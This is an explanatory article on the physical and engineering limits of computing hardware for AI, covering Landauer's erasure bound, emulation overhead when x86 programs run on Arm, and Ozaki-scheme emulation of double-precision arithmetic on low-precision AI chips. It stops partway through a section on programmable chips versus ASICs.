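# Hardware limits on machine intelligence: the physics of silicon and the cost of emulation

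## Two kinds of limit: what physics forbids and what software wastes

Hardware limits on machine intelligence are the bounds that energy, heat, time and materials set on how much a computer can calculate, and therefore on what an AI system running on it can do. Training and running a large AI model consist almost entirely of arithmetic, enough to occupy whole data centres. How much arithmetic a given supply of electricity can support depends partly on physics and partly on software. Programs rarely use all the arithmetic a chip can supply, and some devote most of what they use to work that a better match between program and chip would make unnecessary.

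Hardware limits and wasteful software are easy to confuse, because a slow job looks the same from outside whether the silicon is near its physical limits or the program leaves four fifths of it idle. The two problems call for very different remedies and forecasts.

### Bits, FLOPs and joules

A bit is the smallest unit of information, a choice between two states written as 0 and 1. A chip stores a bit physically, for instance as a high or low voltage at the output of a few transistors, the electrical switches that make up the chip. A FLOP (floating-point operation) is one arithmetic operation, such as a multiplication, on numbers that can have a fractional part. FLOP/s measures speed in operations per second, and FLOP/J measures energy efficiency in operations per joule. A joule is the energy a one-watt device uses in one second.

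Nvidia's H100, a data-centre chip from 2022 with 80 billion transistors, performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 700 watts. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) calculates its efficiency as 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP/J.

That figure holds for only one number format, and any FLOP/J figure is of little use unless the format is stated. A format fixes how many bits each number takes: 64 in FP64, 16 in FP16, 8 in FP8, 4 in FP4, and 8 in INT8, which holds whole numbers. Using fewer bits makes numbers less precise but reduces the energy that arithmetic takes. Schoolbook multiplication pairs every digit of one number with every digit of the other, so multiplying two four-digit numbers takes 16 small products and multiplying two sixteen-digit numbers takes 256. Ho and colleagues therefore assume that energy grows with the square of the number of bits,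 so a 4-bit operation would use one sixteenth the energy of a 16-bit one.

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so sixteen is a bit more than one order. Two orders are a factor of 100, and three are a factor of 1,000. Many quantities in this subject are uncertain by an order of magnitude or more, and an estimate within a factor of three counts as good.

### The least heat an erasure can release

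The best-known physical limit on computing dates from 1961, when the IBM physicist Rolf Landauer argued in *Irreversibility and Heat Generation in the Computing Process* that erasing information must release heat.

He models a bit as a particle in a landscape with two valleys, where the left valley represents 0 and the right represents 1. An operation he calls "restore to one" must leave the particle on the right wherever it began. If the operator knows that the particle is already there, nothing needs to be done. If the operator knows that it is on the left, a force can push it over the hill and then brake it on the way down, recovering the energy used in the push. Neither procedure uses any net energy, but choosing between them requires knowing the bit, whereas a computer applies the same push whatever the data.

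Landauer shows that one push cannot serve both cases without friction. Frictionless motion can also run backwards. If this motion ran backwards, a particle starting at rest in one place, under one set of forces, would end up in two different places, which deterministic mechanics rules out. The single push therefore needs friction, which produces heat.

How much heat follows from entropy, which measures how many physical states a system might be in: S = k ln W, where W is the number of states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. A bit that might be 0 or 1 has twice as many states open to it as a bit that is certainly 1. Resetting it halves W and so lowers its entropy by k ln 2, or 0.693 k. By the second law of thermodynamics the total entropy of a closed system cannot fall, so at least as much entropy has to turn up in the surroundings. At temperature T that means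 heat:

E ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, a warm room, the product is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693 ≈ 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, or about 0.018 electronvolts. One joule is therefore enough for at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. (Some writers, including Ho and colleagues, give 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the factor ln 2.) Cooling the chip lowers the bound in proportion to the temperature, but a refrigerator then has to pump the heat back up to room temperature, and by the second law this uses at least as much energy as the cooling saved.

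Landauer noted that his reasoning did not guarantee that any device could reach the minimum. Experiments have since come close. In 2016 researchers flipped a nanomagnetic bit at 300 kelvin using about 4.2 × 10⁻²¹ joules, 44% above the bound. Reaching the bound exactly would require erasing a bit arbitrarily slowly, because erasing it in a finite time takes extra work, in inverse proportion to the time allowed.

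Some philosophers of physics dispute Landauer's principle. John Earman and John Norton tried to avoid the heat it requires with a two-procedure trick, in which the machine records the bit, then runs one routine if it is 0 and another if it is 1, with neither routine releasing heat. Bennett (2011), in *Notes on Landauer's Principle, Reversible Computation, and Maxwell's Demon*, answers that both routines have to return to the same next instruction. At that point two possible histories merge, the machine keeps no trace of which routine it ran, and heat is released. Orly Shenker proposed a gear that resets a part from either of two positions in a single turn. Bennett replies that real gears have some play. At one instant in the turn, the barrier between the two positions vanishes and the part can suddenly move over twice its former range. This raises entropy by k ln 2, just as when a gas leaks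 into an empty chamber of equal size.

These replies look right, but they require a small concession, which Bennett makes, that the principle is more or less a restatement of the second law. This makes it less of an independent discovery, but also about as secure as anything in physics.

### Why moving a bit is different

The bound applies when an operation makes it impossible to tell what the earlier state was. It does not apply to copying a bit into an empty register. Bennett writes the copy as y := y + x, with y starting at zero, and y := y − x undoes it exactly, so no information is lost and entropy sets no minimum. The bound also does not apply to moving a bit from one place to another. A person could carry a memory across a room, and the friction can be made as small as desired by walking more slowly.

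Freitas, Harunari and Esposito (2026), in *Thermodynamic efficiency of communication channels*, accept that communication has no universal minimum dissipation, but they find a minimum for a broad class of channels in which the sender switches the input abruptly and then holds it until the receiving end has settled. An ordinary logic gate works this way. Each use of such a channel produces entropy of at least k times the information received (in natural units, where one bit is ln 2), so at a fixed temperature T each bit received generates at least kT ln 2 of heat. Erasing a bit has the same minimum, but the minimum for these channels depends on a way of operating them that an engineer could in principle avoid. Dissipation also depends on speed. In many of the examples in *Entropy production in communication channels* (2023), it rises more and more steeply once the transmission rate passes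 a critical value.

Actual chips are nowhere near these limits. Ho and colleagues put the energy needed to send one bit across a chip at about 600 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), which is about 200 million times kT ln 2 and four times their figure for an entire FP16 operation. The reason is CMOS, the standard way of building digital silicon chips. Each signal charges and discharges a wire, and a CMOS circuit loses nearly all of that energy as heat. Moving bits is probably the largest use of energy in a chip, yet physics sets no general minimum on the energy it takes.

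### Limits that stand and limits that fall

A physical limit is a bound on computation set by the laws of physics, which no software can lift. Landauer's bound and the speed of light are two examples. During one tick of the H100's clock, a light signal in a vacuum travels 16 centimetres, so it cannot reach any part of a machine further away than that within the same tick. An engineering limit applies to a given technology and may no longer hold when the technology changes.

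The two kinds of limit are harder to tell apart in practice than the definitions suggest, because engineering limits often involve real physics. *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014) gives an example. Chip makers print circuits with light, and diffraction sets the size of the smallest spot to which a lens can focus light of a given wavelength. For the industry's 193-nanometre lasers and the best lenses, that is 193 ÷ 2.8, or about 69 nanometres, so transistors with 65-nanometre features should have been out of reach. Manufacturers went on to use the same lasers for the 45-nanometre, 22-nanometre and eventually 14-nanometre generations of chips. They did it by distorting the stencil so that the blurred image came out in the shape they wanted. The law of diffraction still held, but the predicted limit on feature size had relied on an unstated assumption that the stencil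 has to look like the picture.

Engineers also overestimate progress. Markov recalls that the semiconductor industry's roadmap once predicted 10-gigahertz processors by the 45-nanometre generation, but they reached only 3 to 4 gigahertz. Heat was the obstacle. Intel had dropped a 4-gigahertz project in 2004 because the chip would have been awkward to cool.

It is therefore useful to ask what any claimed limit assumes besides the laws of physics. Ho and colleagues estimate that CMOS can reach at most roughly 200 times the efficiency of the H100. Their estimate assumes, among other things, that circuits compute digitally, represent information by electric charge, keep memory separate from logic, and lose their stored energy at every switch. These assumptions make it an engineering limit, even though the calculation includes kT ln 2.

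### Emulation: running a program on the wrong machine

An instruction set is the list of basic commands a processor can carry out, such as adding two numbers, fetching a value from memory, or jumping to another point in the program if the last result was zero. Most desktop PCs and many servers use one called x86, while phones and recent Macs use Arm. An Arm chip cannot directly run a program compiled for x86. If nobody can supply an Arm version, perhaps because the source code is lost, the remaining option is emulation, in which software makes one machine reproduce the behaviour of another. The emulation overhead is the time or energy a job takes under emulation divided by what it takes natively, meaning directly on hardware built for it.

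The overhead arises because commands on the two lists do not match one to one. In *ElevatorII*, Chen, McGowan and Franz (2026) describe an x86 subtraction that changes only the lower 16 bits of a storage slot. On Arm it becomes four steps, which subtract, isolate the lower bits of the result, preserve the upper bits of the old value, and join the two. An x86 chip also automatically sets six status flags, which record facts such as whether the result was zero or negative. The emulator has to compute these flags itself unless it can prove that the program never reads them.

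Emulators go about this in three ways:

- **Interpreting.** The emulator reads one instruction, works out what it means, carries out the equivalent steps and moves to the next. It does so afresh every time, so a loop that runs a million times pays for the decoding a million times.
- **Translating while the program runs.** The emulator converts a block of instructions when the program first reaches it, and keeps the result for later passes. Box64, which runs x86 programs on Arm, works like this, as *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* (2026) describes, and the translator itself has to stay in memory on every run.
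- **Translating beforehand.** A tool converts the whole program once, and the result runs alone.

Translating an x86 program before it runs is difficult because its instructions vary in length from one byte to fifteen and it can calculate the destination of a jump while running. No general method can therefore identify, from the file alone, which bytes are instructions and where each one starts. Chen and colleagues' tool avoids this problem by translating an instruction starting at every byte. Its output is 51 times as large as a natively compiled program. It takes 2.5 times as long to run as native code, matching Box64. Apple's Rosetta 2, which runs older x86 programs on Arm-based Macs, uses a stored translation where it has one and otherwise translates during execution.

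The same issue arises with number formats. A chip that handles only short formats can still produce FP64 results, but it needs several short-format operations for each one.

Emulation overhead is never a physical limit. An x86 program runs without it on an x86 chip, and also on an Arm chip once its owner recompiles it.

### Putting the factors together

All of these quantities fit into one identity:

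useful work per second = power × FLOP/J × utilisation ÷ emulation overhead × algorithmic efficiency

Power times FLOP/J gives the chip's peak speed in FLOP/s. Utilisation is the share of that peak which a real job uses. Chips often sit waiting for data, so it can be far below 100%. Dividing by the emulation overhead removes the arithmetic that goes into imitating another machine. Algorithmic efficiency is how much useful result each remaining operation yields, and here the differences can be enormous. Finding a name in an alphabetical list of a million takes up to a million comparisons if the program starts at the top, and about 20 if it keeps halving the list. (Forecasters of AI speak of "effective compute", meaning raw computation multiplied by how much better the software has become at turning it into capability.)

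| Factor | What bounds it | Who could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Cooling, electricity supply, money | Whoever builds and pays for the data centre |
| FLOP/J | Physics, and well before that the chip technology | Chip designers and manufacturers |
| Utilisation | 100% by definition; in practice the speed of memory and networks | Programmers, and the designers of memory and networks |
| Emulation overhead | One, when the job runs natively | Programmers who rewrite or recompile, buyers who pick a matching chip |
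| Algorithmic efficiency | Mathematics, where someone has proved a bound | Researchers |

Physics bounds FLOP/J directly but hardly bounds the software factors. It does reduce utilisation somewhat, because signals take time to cross a machine. Ho and colleagues use only the physical half of the identity when they write FLOP per year as FLOP/J times joules per year. This gives the amount of raw arithmetic, but working out what that arithmetic will accomplish requires the other three factors, which must come from another source.

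Suppose a chip draws 1 kilowatt and performs 10¹³ FLOP/J, so its peak is 10¹⁶ FLOP/s. The job keeps it 20% busy, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The code was written for another machine and runs with a sevenfold overhead, which leaves about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Software has cut throughput by a factor of 5 × 7 = 35. Suppose also that the best chip that physics and the technology allow would reach 3 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/J, 300 times the efficiency of this one.

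An observer who sees only the final output could go wrong in two ways. One is to conclude that the hardware is feeble and that nothing but a new generation of chips will help, when a programmer could recover most of the 35 on the chip already in the rack. The other is to divide the ceiling by the useful output per joule, get about 10,000, and announce that chip makers have four orders of magnitude left. They have 300. The rest belongs to the programmers, who can collect it only once: at full utilisation and with native code, the factor of 35 is gone for good, and any further gain from software has to come from a better algorithm. (The energy bill is a little kinder than the speed, since a chip that is four fifths idle draws less than its full kilowatt.)

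When someone says that a machine has reached its limit, or that it could still improve a thousandfold, it helps to ask which factor they mean and who could change it.

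## Emulation measured: x86 programs on Arm processors and double precision on AI chips

Emulation overhead is the easiest of these factors to measure. A tester compiles the same source program for Arm and for x86, runs both versions on one Arm machine, using a translator for the x86 version, and divides the x86 version's running time by the Arm version's. The machine and the task are the same in both runs, so any difference in time comes from the translation.

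Emulating one instruction set on another slows programs by a factor of about 1.3 to 20, depending mostly on how much work went into the translator and how much of the original machine it has to imitate. On several recent AI chips, however, emulated double-precision arithmetic is faster than the native version.

### One addition, translated

One x86 instruction adds the lowest byte of one register (a storage slot inside the processor) to the lowest byte of another. If the two bytes hold 200 and 56, the sum is 256, one more than a byte can hold, so the result wraps round to 0. The other 56 bits of the destination register keep their old contents.

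Arm processors add whole registers of 32 or 64 bits. A translator therefore has to do the same cutting and merging as for the 16-bit subtraction described earlier. Elevator, a translator from the same team as ElevatorII, expresses the operation like this, as *Deterministic Fully-Static Whole-Binary Translation without Heuristics* sets out:

new value = ((R1 + R2) AND 255) OR (R1 AND NOT 255)

The flags take more work to emulate than the sum. Adding 200 and 56 sets four of the six x86 flags to 1: carry (the sum overflowed the byte), zero (the result is 0), parity (the result has an even number of 1 bits, in this case none) and auxiliary carry (the lower four bits overflowed too, since 8 + 8 = 16). Sign and overflow are 0. Arm has only four flags and none for parity or auxiliary carry, so the translator has to work those two out in extra steps. Even the flags that both machines share can come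 out wrong. The Arm addition produced 256 in a register large enough to hold it, so Arm's zero and carry flags stay at 0 when they should be 1.

Much of this work is wasted even when the program reads the flags, because Elevator computes all six and the conditional jump that follows usually needs only one or two, most often the zero flag.

Computing addresses also takes extra instructions. A single x86 instruction can fetch a value from "start of the table, plus 8 times the row number, plus 24". An Arm load can add either a scaled row number or a constant to the start, but not both, so the full sum needs a separate addition first.

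Memory ordering matters only when processor cores share data, but preserving it in emulation can then slow a program considerably. Suppose one core writes a message and then sets a marker that means "ready". On x86, any other core that sees the marker will also see the message. On Arm, the two writes may become visible in either order unless the program has a barrier instruction between them, and an x86 program has no such barrier because x86 doesn't require one. No general procedure can find the best places for barriers in a compiled program. Putting them everywhere is safe but slows the program down. Apple avoided the problem in hardware. Its chips have a mode that follows the x86 memory order, and Rosetta 2 uses it.

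### What translation costs

In May 2026, the Elevator team compared its tool with Box64 and QEMU, the most widely used emulator on Linux. The team ran SPECint 2006, a suite of twelve programs that includes a compiler, a chess engine and a video encoder, on a server with a 64-core Arm processor, the Ampere Altra. The averages below are for the common compiler setting -O2.

| Translator | Running time ÷ native | Instructions executed ÷ native |
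|---|---|---|
| Box64 | 1.58 | 1.94 |
| Elevator | 4.88 | 7.12 |
| QEMU | 7.24 | 9.36 |

Running time is the number of instructions times the average number of clock cycles per instruction. At the more aggressive setting, -O3, Elevator executed 7.05 times as many instructions as native code, but each took an average of 0.445 cycles, compared with 0.655 for native code, a ratio of 0.68. Both averages are below one because the processor works on several instructions at once. Multiplying 7.05 by 0.68 gives a slowdown of about 4.8, which matches the measured 4.79.

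The slowdown therefore comes entirely from the length of the translated program, and the chip offsets part of it. The translated code consists of simple, mostly independent steps, which the processor can overlap more easily than the denser native code. The translated program finishes about 2.2 instructions per cycle, a crude measure of how well it uses the chip, compared with 1.5 for the native program, but it takes nearly five times as long to finish the job. The energy overhead is probably larger than the time overhead because the chip has to fetch and decode all the extra instructions.

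The slowdown varied widely between programs, from 3.3 to 33 for QEMU and from 2.3 to 9.9 for Elevator. Elevator supports only single-threaded programs, so its figures exclude the overhead of enforcing memory ordering. The suite tests integer workloads rather than the floating-point arithmetic of scientific programs.

Box64's result shows how much of the overhead better software can remove. Its developers have spent years writing short Arm sequences by hand for common x86 patterns. Elevator's developers described each x86 instruction in portable C and let a compiler generate the Arm code. This approach is easier to check and to move to other processors, but it produces longer programs. Box64's overhead was higher in the ElevatorII comparison (2.5) than here (1.58). An overhead figure depends on the translator, the programs and the machine, so it does not carry over well to other programs.

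Apple's Rosetta 2 has even lower overhead than Box64. When the first Arm-based Macs came out in late 2020, x86 programs under Rosetta 2 scored about 78% of native speed on Geekbench, a popular benchmark, which is an overhead factor of about 1.3. Box64 was measured on SPECint, so the size of the gap is only roughly known. Apple had the advantage of designing both the chip and the translator.

QEMU is slower partly because it supports about 30 instruction sets. *Boosting Cross-Architectural Emulation Performance by Foregoing the Intermediate Representation Model* (Parker, 2025) describes how QEMU first translates each instruction into an intermediate language and then translates that into the host's instructions. Direct translation would require 870 translators, one for each ordered pair of instruction sets, whereas the intermediate language requires 30 translators into it and 30 out of it.

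Parker argues that this detour is very inefficient, based on a test in which a simple interpreter ran 35 times faster than QEMU. The test does not support so strong a conclusion, because it ran 2 million instructions in sequence with hardly any branches, so QEMU translated each instruction and used the translation only once. On a chessboard puzzle, an ordinary program with loops, QEMU took 0.8 seconds and the interpreter took 7.1. Translation saves time when the program reuses the translated code, and most real programs spend nearly all their time in loops.

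The overhead grows again when an emulator has to reproduce an entire computer, including its operating system, instead of one program. In *A System-Level Dynamic Binary Translator using Automatically-Learned Translation Rules*, Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2024) found that programs took 18.7 times as long to run under QEMU in this mode as they did natively. They ran Arm programs on an Intel x86 host, the reverse of running x86 programs on Arm, and QEMU translated each Arm instruction into about 17.4 x86 instructions.

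Memory access was the main cause of the slowdown. An operating system gives every program its own map of memory, and the processor normally looks up each address in hardware. QEMU does this lookup in software, which takes about 20 instructions, and a third of the instructions in these programs access memory. The lookups alone account for nearly 7 of the 17.4. QEMU also checks for interrupts, such as a key press, at the start of every block of code. Jiang and colleagues reduced the slowdown to 13.8 by doing less saving and restoring of registers around these lookups and checks.

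### Does the native instruction set matter?

The sevenfold instruction count comes from reproducing the side effects of x86 instructions, even though the original programmer never wanted most of those effects. Arm does not need more instructions than x86 to do the same job. When the Elevator team compiled the SPECint programs directly for both, the Arm versions needed on average 0.96 times as many instructions as the x86 versions.

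This agrees with older work on real chips. *Power Struggles* (Blem, Menon and Sankaralingam, 2013) compared Arm and x86 processors, and *ISA Wars* (Blem, Menon and colleagues, 2015) extended the study to seven platforms and a third instruction set, MIPS. The processors differed greatly in speed and power, but the researchers traced those differences to what each was designed for, such as a phone or a server. They found neither style of instruction set inherently more energy-efficient. Modern x86 chips break their complicated instructions into simpler internal ones before executing them, so after that the two kinds of chip do much the same work. Chips and Cheese's *ARM or x86?* reaches the same conclusion and gives more importance to predicting branches and keeping the processor supplied with data.

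Those measurements are more than ten years old, and a difference of a few per cent could easily have gone undetected. Still, the choice of instruction set makes little difference to a program compiled for it, while emulating the other instruction set can slow a program down by a factor of five.

### What theory guarantees

A theorem about Turing machines also limits how much emulation can slow a computation. A Turing machine is the standard theoretical model of a computer. It has a fixed set of rules and one or more tapes, each with a head that reads, writes and moves one cell at a time. In 1966 Hennie and Stearns proved that a machine with two tapes can simulate T steps of a machine with any number of tapes in at most about c × T × log T steps, where c depends on the simulated machine but not on T.

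The simulated heads can move far apart, and running back and forth between them could take about T² steps in total. Hennie and Stearns keep the heads in one place and slide the contents of the tapes past them. They divide each tape into zones of 1, 2, 4, 8 cells and so on, and leave some slack in every zone, so most moves rearrange only the smallest zones. Rearranging a zone of 1,024 cells takes on the order of 1,024 steps but happens only about once in 1,024 moves. Each zone therefore adds a roughly constant number of steps per move, and a job of T steps involves only about log T zones, or 30 for a billion steps.

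Real processors do better than this because they can jump straight to any memory address. If the two machines handle numbers of similar size, an interpreter spends at most a fixed number of host instructions on each guest instruction, so the relative overhead does not grow with the length of the job. Elevator's measurements fit this pattern, with the instruction count rising by between 5.0 and 8.8 times across the twelve programs at -O2. In theory, the fixed number need not be small, and it may be very large for systems as different as a brain and a graphics processor.

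Emulating a quantum computer on an ordinary one is the known case where the overhead grows exponentially. Writing down the state of n quantum bits takes 2ⁿ complex numbers. For 50 quantum bits that is about 10¹⁵ numbers, or 18 petabytes at 16 bytes each, and every further quantum bit doubles it. Other methods save memory but take exponentially long. Some restricted kinds of quantum program are easy to simulate. For general programs, the best known methods need exponential time or memory, but no one has proved that a better method is impossible.

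### Building long numbers from short ones

Weather models, molecular simulations and much of engineering use FP64, or double precision. An FP64 number holds 53 significant bits, about 16 decimal digits, plus an exponent that places the binary point. AI models need far fewer digits, and demand for AI has led chip makers to favor lower precision. *DGEMM without FP64 Arithmetic* (Mukunoki, 2025) reports that the peak speed of Nvidia's matrix units in FP16 was 16 times that in FP64 on the A100 (2020), about 30 times on the H100 (2022) and 125 times on the GB200 (2024).

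Scientists can get their long numbers back by emulation. The usual method is the Ozaki scheme, which Katsuhisa Ozaki and colleagues published in 2012, and its principle is ordinary long multiplication. Suppose a machine can multiply only two-digit numbers and the task is 1234 × 5678. Split the numbers into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78, then multiply every part by every part:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts ten-thousands
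- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 936 + 1,904 = 2,840, which counts hundreds
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts ones

Adding 6,720,000, 284,000 and 2,652 gives 7,006,652, the exact answer.

The scheme does this with whole matrices, which are tables of numbers. It first brings the entries in each row of the left matrix, and in each column of the right one, to a common scale. It then cuts the entries into slices of a few bits, which turns each FP64 matrix into a stack of low-precision matrices. The chip's matrix units multiply every slice of the left matrix by every slice of the right one, and the scheme then shifts the results into place and adds them up.

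The middle step has to be exact, or rounding errors would overwhelm the lower digits. Each entry of a matrix product is a sum of k small products, and the chip keeps that sum in a format with 24 significant bits. An FP8 slice holds 4 significant bits, so a product of two takes up to 8, which leaves 16 bits of room for adding them up. The chip can therefore add up to 2¹⁶ (65,536) products without rounding.

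Covering 53 bits takes 11 FP8 slices, which requires 11 × 11 = 121 matrix multiplications. A newer version, Ozaki-II, needs fewer because it works with remainders. To multiply 1234 by 5678, for example, it can divide each number by 256, 255 and 253 and keep only the remainders, which all fit in 8 bits. Multiplying the matching remainders and taking remainders again gives 188, 17 and 70. The only number between 0 and 256 × 255 × 253 = 16,515,840 with those three remainders is 7,006,652, the product. The Chinese remainder theorem guarantees that there is only one because no two of the divisors share a factor greater than 1. With this method, the number of matrix multiplications grows in proportion to the length of the numbers instead of its square, and 14 divisors are enough for FP64 on INT8 hardware.

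FP8 hardware is harder to use. The format can represent every whole number up to 16 but skips some above that, so each remainder has to be split into two FP8 numbers. Multiplying two of these pairs would normally take four products, but Karatsuba's method needs only three. In the example above, it finds the middle line with one multiplication instead of two: (12 + 34) × (56 + 78) = 6,164, and subtracting 672 and 2,652 leaves 2,840. *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) uses this method and a related shortcut to need only 12 divisors with three products each, or 36 products in all.

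### Why the emulated version can be faster

Nvidia's Rubin chip performs 33 teraFLOP/s (trillion floating-point operations per second) in native FP64. Nvidia's published figure for emulated FP64 matrix multiplication is 200 teraFLOP/s. By the definition used so far, the emulation overhead is 33 ÷ 200, or about one sixth, although an overhead below one should be impossible if the native hardware is good.

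Emulation is faster because of how Nvidia used the chip's area. Rubin performs 17,500 teraFLOP/s in FP8, 530 times its native FP64 speed. Emulated FP64 runs at 200 teraFLOP/s, so each emulated operation takes the capacity of about 88 FP8 operations. Even with that overhead, emulation is about six times as fast as native FP64 (530 ÷ 88 ≈ 6).

Short multipliers are also smaller, so FP8 would be ahead even on a chip that divided its area evenly. If area, like energy in Ho and colleagues' estimate, grows with the square of the number of bits, an even split would give about 64 FP8 operations for every FP64 one, and emulation at 88 apiece would lose. That is a crude calculation, but it suggests that most of emulation's advantage on Rubin comes from Nvidia's decision about what to build. No law of physics fixes the ratio at 530. (The same rule prices one FP64 operation at 64 FP8 ones in energy,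 so 36 FP8 products need not be wasteful, before counting the slicing and the extra memory traffic.)

If area is the explanation, emulation should help most where native FP64 is weakest, and it does. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Anders and colleagues, all at Nvidia, 2025) reports gains of up to 2.3 times on the GB200, which has fairly strong FP64 units, and up to 13.2 times on the RTX Pro 6000, which has hardly any. *DGEMM with Ozaki Scheme I/II on FP4 Tensor Cores* (Hayashi, Hoshino and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.85 teraFLOP/s with native FP64 on a workstation version of the RTX Pro 6000, 15.3 with a method built on FP4 and 36.4 with one built on INT8.

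The best format to build on also depends on the chip. Rubin can do only 250 trillion INT8 operations per second, and dividing that by 14 gives about 18 trillion, less than its native FP64 speed. Because the INT8 method offers no speedup on Rubin, Uchino and colleagues adapted the scheme to FP8. Their model predicts that the FP8 version could be well above Nvidia's figure of 200 trillion.

Emulation does not speed up the multiplication of small matrices. The work of slicing and reassembly is proportional to the number of entries, while the work of multiplication grows faster, so only large matrices save enough time to make up for the extra steps. On Nvidia's B200, emulated products with 1,024 rows and columns ran at 0.1 to 0.7 times native speed.

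Whole applications gain less than isolated multiplications because the rest of the program runs no faster. NVIDIA's *Unlocking Tensor Core Performance with Floating Point Emulation in cuBLAS* gives a speed-up of 1.5 times for Quantum Espresso, a materials-science package, with the default accuracy setting on the RTX Pro 6000. With only 39 bits, the speed-up rises to nearly 3 times, and the results still agree to 12 significant digits.

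### AMD's objections and Nvidia's guarantees

AMD, Nvidia's main rival in this market, has kept its native FP64 hardware and argues that emulation cannot replace it. At the Supercomputing conference in November, AMD said that Ozaki schemes suit less than 10% of high-performance computing workloads and triple memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*).

The 10% figure comes from AMD, which has a commercial interest in selling its chips, but the reasoning behind it is sound. The Ozaki scheme multiplies dense matrices, while many simulations spend their time on other operations, or on matrices that are mostly zeros, where fetching data takes longer than arithmetic. A project at Argonne National Laboratory in the US, *Evaluating FP64 and FP32 Emulation*, aims to establish when emulation is safe and when its overhead is prohibitive.

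Emulation may more than triple the memory needed. Two FP64 matrices of 16,384 rows and columns and their product take up 6.4 gigabytes. Uchino and colleagues calculate that multiplying them takes another 27 gigabytes of working space with the INT8 method and another 55 with the FP8 method. A programmer can reduce this by handling the matrices in blocks, but the calculation then runs somewhat slower.

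Accuracy is the more serious objection. Joseph George, who runs AMD's AI and supercomputing business, said in June 2026 that scientific computing and simulation cannot compromise on precision, according to TechNews' *AMD 重申 FP64 不退位，混合精準度成 HPC 未來核心策略* (2026). Emulation can lose small numbers because all the entries in a row share one scale. If one entry is 1,000,000 and another is 0.001234, keeping a fixed number of digits, counted from the top of the larger entry, may cut off the smaller one entirely. Native FP64 avoids this by giving every number its own exponent. A slice format wide enough for every FP64 value would need about 2,100 bits, far too many to be practical.

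Schwarz and colleagues answer with software that inspects the matrices first and works out how many bits they need. For one row x and one column y, the number of extra bits is

extra bits = (largest exponent in x) + (largest exponent in y) − (largest exponent among the products xᵢyᵢ)

Suppose x = (1024, 1) and y = (1, 1024). The largest entry in each vector is 2¹⁰, and both products are also 2¹⁰, so the formula gives 10 + 10 − 10 = 10 extra bits. These bits are necessary because each small entry is multiplied by a large one, and each product is half of the answer. If y is (1024, 1), the large entries are multiplied together and the largest product is 2²⁰. No extra bits are needed then, because the small entries barely affect the sum. The software adds one more bit for safety. To save time, it examines blocks of entries instead of single ones, using a method whose estimate of the bits needed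 may be too high but never too low.

If the matrices need more bits than emulation can supply without becoming slower than native FP64, the software switches to native FP64. In a test with deliberately extreme ranges of numbers, emulation with a fixed number of bits lost accuracy, while the version with the switch matched native results. The checks together take less than 10% of the running time. In Hayashi and colleagues' test, every emulated method was more accurate than native FP64, which rounds repeatedly as it adds up thousands of products.

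This works well for matrix multiplication, but it depends on having native FP64 hardware as a fallback. Nvidia's B300 has a native FP64 throughput of 1.2 teraFLOP/s, compared with 37 on the B200. A B300 would still multiply a difficult matrix correctly, but about thirty times more slowly than a B200.

Schwarz and colleagues acknowledge that their method also does not strictly follow IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, which specifies how to handle special values such as infinity and NaN ("not a number", the result of dividing zero by zero, for example). The method treats negative zero as plain zero. It switches to native arithmetic when the input contains infinities or NaNs, but it does not always produce them during a calculation where native FP64 would. These differences will not matter in most simulations, but a program that checks for NaNs to detect errors might miss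 one.

Users disagree too. Satoshi Matsuoka, who directs the computational science centre at Japan's RIKEN institute, argues that native FP64 is not the best way to run certain workloads on new Nvidia chips and that Ozaki-II on FP8 can keep the same precision (ServerNews, *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль*, 2026). His argument seems right for users who already own the chips and mostly multiply large matrices.

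A buyer who has yet to choose a chip can compare Rubin with AMD's MI430X, due in 2027. AMD projects 288 teraFLOP/s of native FP64 for the MI430X, while Rubin reaches 200 by emulation. Native FP64 also avoids the slicing, the extra memory and the restriction to matrix products. But the MI430X will reach only 9,200 teraFLOP/s in FP4, about a quarter of Rubin's 35,000. Nvidia is also preparing a separate chip for scientific simulation. Guyot (2026) reports in *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* that it will have more than 50,000 general-purpose cores and arrive in 2028.

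## What a programmable chip costs compared with a specialised one

A programmable chip uses extra energy to be able to run different programs, even when the program it is running is native. A general-purpose processor needs an instruction for every step, and handling the instruction usually takes far more energy than the arithmetic itself. An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) avoids most of this overhead because its designers build one job into the wiring. On simple arithmetic, an ASIC can use several hundred times less energy than a processor.

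This loss lowers the FLOP/J term of the identity given earlier. It is not physically necessary, but a programmer can reduce it only as far as the chip's instructions allow. A chip designer can remove nearly all of it by making the chip less flexible. AI chips already lack much of that flexibility, so specialising them further would gain a good deal less than comparisons with ordinary processors suggest.

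### Where the energy of an instruction goes

To add two numbers, a processor fetches the instruction from a small, fast memory called a cache, decodes it, schedules it among the other instructions in progress, reads the two numbers from registers, adds them and writes the result back. Horowitz (2014) estimated the energy of these steps for chips of the 45-nanometre generation. The whole instruction takes about 70 picojoules (a picojoule is 10⁻¹² joules), of which adding two 32-bit whole numbers takes 0.1. Fetching the instruction from the cache takes about 25 picojoules and using the registers takes about 6. Most of the rest is used for control, which includes decoding and scheduling.

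Harder arithmetic makes up a slightly larger share of the energy an instruction uses. Multiplying two FP16 numbers and adding the product to a running total takes about 1.5 picojoules, or 2%. Reading a number from main memory takes 1,300 to 2,600 picojoules, far more than everything else, and an ASIC uses the same energy to read the same number from the same memory.

The overhead shrinks if one instruction performs many operations, because they share it:

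energy per operation = a + I ÷ n

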